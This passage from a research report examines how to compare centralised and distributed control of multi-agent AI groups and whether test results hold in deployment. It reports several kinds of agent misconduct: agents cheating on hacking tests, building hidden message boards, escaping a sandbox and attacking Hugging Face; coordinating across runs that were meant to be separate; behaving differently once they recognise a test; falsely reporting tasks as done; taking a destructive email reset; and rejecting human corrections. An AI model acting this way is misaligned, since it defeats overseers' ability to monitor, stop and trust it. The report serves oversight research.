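The excess is largest, at 300 tonnes, when the disobedient agent is the orchestrator or, in the ring, the one peer that receives the order. If each agent in a group is equally likely to disobey, the average excess is (300 + 5 × 80)/6 = 117 tonnes with an orchestrator and (300 + 2 × 90 + 2 × 80)/5 = 128 tonnes in the ring. The orchestrator's group does worse on average only if the orchestrator is the disobedient agent in more than about a fifth of cases.

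The overseer can avoid the worst case in either group by writing to all five fishing agents directly. If they all obey, there is no excess, and if one ignores the order, the excess is 60 tonnes. In this example, the overseer's access to the agents makes more difference than whether control is centralised or distributed.

A relapse could also change the result. Suppose everyone in the orchestrator's group obeys from the second round, but one agent goes back to 10 tonnes in round 8. It overfishes by 5 tonnes in each of the last five rounds, which doubles the group's total overfishing from 25 to 50 tonnes. A test that ended after six rounds would miss the relapse.

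GovSim's own measures would be misleading here. A group that ignored the order completely would keep the lake full, survive all 12 rounds and score 100 per cent for efficiency, while an obedient group would score 50 per cent because it would catch half of what the lake can sustain. A high score on a cooperation game therefore doesn't show that a group is easy to correct.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

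To attribute a difference to the arrangement, researchers have to keep everything else the same. The table lists the main things to match.

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model and its settings | Model choice can matter more than the arrangement. In ORBIT, single agents carried out 0 per cent of harmful browser tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27 per cent with Llama 70B. |
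| Tools | If only the orchestrator can cancel a task, the test compares having a cancel command with not having one. |
| Tokens | Extra reasoning can look like good organisation. In Rehm's game, it raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, while giving one agent sole power raised it to 15 per cent. |
| Information | A leader may do better because it knows more, as in Faulkner and colleagues' game. |
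| The overseer's access | If the overseer can write to all five peers but only to the orchestrator in the other group, the fishing example gives 0 tonnes of excess against 25. |

Matching tokens is difficult. Kim and colleagues tried to match computing budgets, but their groups still took far more steps than their single agents. A researcher can instead give every group the same total number of tokens and let the group divide them between messages and work.

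The wording of prompts also affects how agents behave. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents how they felt about each other and kept the rest of the game the same. Friendlier relations generally helped the resource last. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral gave different results from not mentioning relations. A prompt that calls one agent the manager may therefore change how the others treat it, independently of any power it has.

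An orchestrator is useful partly because it sees every worker's results, so researchers must decide whether to show the peers those results too. Doing so isolates the effect of authority, but it tests an unusual group of peers. If each arrangement instead shares information in its normal way, researchers compare realistic designs but can't tell which feature made the difference. A thorough study would run both versions.

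### How many runs it takes

Language models behave differently from run to run, so a fair comparison also needs enough runs. Suppose one arrangement does harm in 30 per cent of runs and the other in 20 per cent. By the usual standard, a test should detect a real difference of this size 80 per cent of the time (its power) and report a difference where none exists only 5 per cent of the time (its significance level). The number of runs needed for each arrangement is approximately

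n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16)/0.01 ≈ 290.

Larger differences between the arrangements can be detected with fewer runs, but comparing rates of rare harms takes many more. About 59 runs per arrangement are enough to distinguish a rate of 30 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but distinguishing 3 per cent from 2 per cent takes about 3,800.

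Few studies in this field come close to these numbers. Rehm had 40 runs per condition, which gives less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 20 per cent. Faulkner and colleagues ran each setting ten times, and Akkil and colleagues report a single run per world. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15. If the newcomer had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance nearly half the time.

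The 290 runs have to be independent. Five agents in one run read each other's messages and share the same lake, so they don't count as five separate tests. Shen, Shang and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error with the whole run as the unit. If the behaviour of agents in the same run has a correlation of 0.7, 58 runs of five agents provide 290 observations but only as much information as 76 independent ones.

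Scoring errors further increase the number of runs needed. ORBIT's automatic judge agreed with a human on 91 per cent of a sample. If a judge misclassifies 9 per cent of harmful runs and 9 per cent of harmless ones, true harm rates of 30 and 20 per cent will appear as 33.6 and 25.4 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.2, so the study needs about 480 runs per arrangement.

Giving both arrangements the same tasks can reduce the number needed, because some tasks lead to harm under both arrangements and others under neither. If 20 per cent of tasks lead to harm under exactly one arrangement, running about 155 tasks once under each arrangement is enough to detect the same difference. ORBIT compares conditions this way where they share tasks.

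## Why experimental results may not hold in deployment

Even a fair comparison with hundreds of runs shows only how the two arrangements behave in the experiment. External validity is the extent to which the result holds elsewhere. A typical experiment so far uses fewer than ten copies of one language model for a few hours, with simplified tools and one user who means no harm. A company's deployment may differ on all these points, and some of the differences affect an orchestrator's team and a group of peers differently.

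### Few agents, and copies of one model

Small groups seldom show rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 5,000 discovers a way to contact agents it should not be able to reach. A test with five agents will reveal this 0.1 per cent of the time, but with 20,000 agents, at least one will discover it 98 per cent of the time. If other agents can read what that agent writes, they could learn the method from it.

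Group size also affects how an arrangement works. Suppose each worker reports to the orchestrator every five minutes, and the orchestrator needs ten seconds to read a report. With three workers, reading takes up 10 per cent of the orchestrator's time. With 30, it takes up all of its time, and a stop order that joins the same queue has to wait. Peers that read everything the others post reach the same limit at about the same group size. Results from groups of five are therefore a poor guide to how either arrangement works with 50.

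Most experiments also use copies of one model, while in deployment agents from several companies may share a marketplace or a code store. The simulated towns of Emergence World suggest that results from single-model groups can't predict how a mixed group will behave. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, every agent survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, and none survived in the GPT and Grok towns. The mixed town had fewer crimes than the Gemini town (352 compared with 683), but only three of its ten agents survived. Each town was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

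Testing copies of one model is sometimes more realistic than testing a mix of different models, because a company that runs its own orchestrator and workers may well use the same model for all of them.

### Short runs

An agent that works for weeks can't keep its whole history in context, so it has to summarise. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives some idea of how this affects a group. It started with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day, each with its own computer and access to a group chat. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long.

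If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of keeping an overseer's instruction in each of these summaries, and never recovers it once lost, it will still have the instruction after five summaries with probability 0.90 and after fifty with probability 0.36. A test that lasts 200 actions, with five summaries, would make the instruction look almost permanent, but after 2,000 actions and fifty summaries most agents would have lost it.

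Summaries can also turn a mistake into a settled fact. The Village's agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them, and one of them later wrote a history praising the group for trusting its collective experience. In another case, the agents voted out a member that had stopped working properly. An administrator explained that the cause was a technical fault, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded that the member had falsely claimed to have platform problems.

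Kozobarich reports that the agents usually accept human corrections without trouble, so these cases show what can happen but not how often. They concern persistence, the part of controllability that is hardest to measure in short experiments. In a group of peers, a rejected correction can enter the shared record, where later agents will find it. An orchestrator could keep the correct version and repeat it to its workers, but if its summary is wrong, it will repeat the error.

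The Village's agents also had trouble judging when to stop. Asked what they might do with a tool for hiring people, they kept adding features to a plan for a worldwide scavenger hunt until it became unworkable. At other times they stopped too early. When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others did the same, and the project eventually needed an automatic reminder to get idle agents working again. If agents stop because a peer has stopped, a distributed group might be easier to halt than tests of single agents suggest. But nobody had ordered these agents to stop, and the Village has no similar group with an orchestrator for comparison.

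### Simplified tools

Real tools can be missing, broken or more powerful than anyone intended, in ways that the designer of a simulated tool may not have thought of. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week study from February 2026 in which twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had real email accounts, a chat server, permanent storage and a shell, which lets an agent run commands on its computer.

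A researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to keep a secret, and later to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, but the researcher kept pressing, and it eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked for confirmation twice, then went ahead. The agent lost access to its mail, which harmed its owner. This would not have happened in a benchmark that gave the agent a working way to delete emails.

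In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. An overseer who asks a group of agents whether it has stopped could get a similarly false answer. Simulations with a game master, like those in Concordia, are likely to miss this problem.

### One principal and no opponents

Most experiments have one user, who has authority over the agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, each agent had one owner but could receive messages from many other people, and agents repeatedly obeyed people who had no authority over them. A group of agents that stops promptly when anyone tells it to would do well in most tests of obedience, but in deployment a competitor could halt it.

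The researchers were also trying to break the agents and could learn from each failed attempt, which isn't possible with fixed test cases. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries. A benchmark that includes it once will probably miss the weakness, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from failures will do better. An attacker would also target the orchestrator if there is one, so a test that corrupts an agent at random understates the risk to a centralised group.

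Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each, and didn't estimate how often they occur. Their setup also didn't follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which isn't meant for use by several people. The study is good evidence that outsiders can redirect an agent with real tools, but much weaker evidence about stopping a persistent group, because people started most of the agents' actions and there was no team under an orchestrator for comparison.

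Live settings can have far more principals. Huxiu also describes a temporary community in California where 239 residents each brought an agent for four weeks in June 2026. The agents looked for people their owners might like to meet and recommended 572 meetings, and both sides accepted 147 of them. Each owner could turn down a meeting but could not correct the whole group. The agents also drafted a charter for themselves, which gave them a second set of rules besides their owners' instructions.

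Results may also fail to hold in deployment because some experiments use language models in place of people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones and found that the simulated users made tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shop customers' requests varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated how well agents performed with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

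These studies measured task performance, but a simulated overseer could produce misleading results in the same way. If it is too easily satisfied, it will give fewer corrections than a person would. If it always writes clear orders, the test won't show how an orchestrator handles a vague one.

### Agents that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these.

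Models recognise some of the games described earlier even more easily. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) tested whether six recent models could infer the purpose of 576 simulations of social behaviour from their instructions. The models were right in 65 per cent of cases overall, 91 per cent for public-goods and shared-resource games, 95 per cent for bargaining games and 25 per cent for open-ended societies. In an earlier pilot with older models and fewer studies, the overall figure was 51 per cent. A model trained on text about fishing games can reproduce the behaviour expected of a good player, but may not show the same restraint with a company's computing budget.

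Both studies asked the models directly, so they measured the ability to recognise a test. A model with that ability may not think about being tested while it works, or may not act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another that found recognising a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment evaluation results.

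Agents that behave differently when they recognise a test could distort a comparison of centralised and distributed control. Suppose agents obey a stop order 99 per cent of the time when they think they are in a test and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. Suppose also that peers, who all read the full request, recognise 90 per cent of tests, while workers, who see only fragments, recognise 30 per cent. In the experiment, peers will obey about 97 per cent of the time and workers about 86 per cent. If neither group mistakes real work for a test, both will obey 80 per cent of the time in deployment, because the difference in the experiment came entirely from how often each group recognised the test.

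Prompts can also distort results by telling agents how to behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated a simulation whose original prompt told agents to favour news that fitted their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed a false story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. It also repeated a simulation in which agents passed a message along a chain and were told to be as accurate as possible. The message lost its meaning faster when the researchers removed that instruction. If a chain of peers reliably relays an overseer's order in an experiment, some of that reliability may therefore come from the prompt.

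### When the arrangement itself changes

Experiments comparing centralised and distributed control assume that a group keeps the arrangement its designers gave it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to work separately, but they set up a hidden message board in a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, some of which may have had no solution, and those that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

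The first message dates from May 2026. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July didn't know how significant the activity was. Their repairs unintentionally cleared the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July and used it over the next few days to organise the attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to the attack the next day.

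On the board, the agents divided the work, offered each other help and waited when peers asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that one agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. In less than a week, independent agents had become a group of peers and then, in part, a hierarchy that no person had designed.

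OpenAI could not have stopped the group by instructing an orchestrator, because there was none, or by cutting links shown in its diagram of the system, because the diagram would have shown none. Activity against Hugging Face dropped after the runs of the attack's main coordinators ended. But many other agents' runs had also ended by then, and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for, so Wijk and colleagues can't isolate the effect of losing the coordinators. The drop therefore doesn't establish that removing coordinators is an effective way to halt a group.

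Anderson had found no evidence that any of the agents tried to stop the others, but OpenAI's account, published on the same day, describes some that refused to take part and a few that took destructive action to prevent a transfer of private data. Still, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

The agents also knew that they were being tested, and this made their behaviour worse. Many already had the answers they needed but believed that a grader would check how they had got them, so they went on attacking Hugging Face to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this. A group that recognises a test may therefore look either less safe or safer than it would be in ordinary use.

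The tests in the incident ran with fewer protections than OpenAI's products have, so they don't measure how those products behave. According to Anderson, OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring systems and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI confirms that its monitors of the agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. It later found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

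The three independent investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out errors or deception in its analysis.

Unplanned coordination isn't confined to one company's models. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were supposed to be separate. Researchers who compare control arrangements should therefore record which agents actually influence each other at both the start and the end of a run.

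### How well a simulation can predict real use

The best evidence that simulations can predict behaviour in deployment concerns single models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these responses, used the counts to forecast the new model's behaviour after release and compared the forecasts with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

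Across 60 forecasts, the simulation's predicted rates and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Models also rarely recognised the simulation as a test. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives the study's figures for GPT-5.2, which classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests.

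Forecasts can correlate highly with actual rates and still have large individual errors when some behaviours are far more common than others. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 responses, when the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Even an error of a factor of two would be too large to distinguish an arrangement that does harm in 30 per cent of runs from one that does so in 20 per cent.

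Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't behave realistically. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The study didn't simulate groups of agents or stop orders, but differences between environments are likely to cause larger errors for groups, because groups depend on tools even more than a chatbot does and each agent's action changes what the others see next.

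### Testing one claim in stages

The same approach could test whether a result about control holds in real use. For example, the claim that an orchestrator makes a group easier to stop first needs to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. One version would be that, in a company's own group of 20 programming agents, a larger share of agents stops within a minute of the order with an orchestrator than without one, and the stop lasts for at least a day. The same cancel command would be available in both arrangements.

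The next step is to calibrate the experiment using real logs of how often agents read new messages, how long their programs run, and how often they start helpers. Suppose the logs show that orchestrators read new messages every four minutes, while peers check their board every two. If a stop order arrives at a random moment and agents stop as soon as it reaches them, on average 25 per cent of the orchestrator's group will have stopped after a minute, compared with 50 per cent of the peers. The company would then know without running an experiment that the claim fails for its system, unless it changed its software so that stop orders interrupt the orchestrator.

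If the claim holds, the researchers should predict the results for tasks and models they haven't yet tested, much as Kim and colleagues did for task performance, and record those predictions before running the new tests. They should also record a simple alternative forecast, such as that centralised and distributed control give the same results. If that forecast is just as accurate, the calibrated simulation hasn't improved the predictions.

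They can then make the tests larger and more realistic:

| Stage | What the researchers add | Observation that would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small sandbox | Five agents with working tools and a stop order halfway | Peers stop as fast as the orchestrator's group, or faster |
| 2. Long runs | Several days of work, with memory summaries | The orchestrator reassigns cancelled work, while peers stay stopped |
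| 3. Full size | All 20 agents, then more | The orchestrator falls behind, or its workers carry on through a channel of their own |
| 4. Opponents | People who try to block the order or corrupt an agent | Attackers keep the orchestrator's group running more often than the peers |
| 5. Limited real use | Low-risk work for the company | Real stop orders take effect no faster with an orchestrator |

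Earlier results remain valid if a later stage fails. If the orchestrator's advantage disappears at stage 4, the claim may still hold for a group of agents that no outsider can reach. A test with agents from several owners would need a new claim, because each owner can stop only its own agents.

Changing one condition at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote and reviewed research papers for twelve weeks, first in one laboratory, then in five and finally in 35. It is a rare example of a live system that grew in stages, but the number of owners grew along with the size of the project, so either could have caused a change between stages.

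Schmidt Sciences wants to fund testbeds in 2026 that are scalable, true to the behaviour of leading agents, safe, reproducible and externally valid. Externally valid means that researchers can state when their conclusions should and shouldn't be trusted. The first two criteria conflict. If a leading model costs $50 per agent per day, researchers with $50,000 can run 200 groups of five for a day, or a single group of 1,000. With a small model that costs 50 cents, they could run 100 groups of 1,000, but it may respond differently to a stop order.

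Schmidt Sciences suggests training small models to imitate leading ones. Researchers could check the imitation by running both kinds of model in groups of five, where they can afford to run the leading ones. If centralised groups stop faster with one kind of model and distributed groups stop faster with the other, large runs with small models can't show which arrangement would stop faster with leading models. Matching results would be encouraging but wouldn't guarantee a match in groups of 1,000.

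Realism also conflicts with safety. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a real shared service that was included so they could install software. A sealed copy of the service would have been safer, but it might not have had the same flaws. The first four stages therefore need monitoring and an outside switch that doesn't depend on the agents, even when the experiment tests how the agents behave without such controls.

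At the last stage, agents could again recognise that they were being tested if a drill used an obvious test message. The company could instead assign ordinary jobs at random to centralised or distributed control and use the stop orders it has to give anyway, for example when a customer cancels a project. These would accumulate slowly. If one stop in ten failed on average, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that 30 in a row succeeded.
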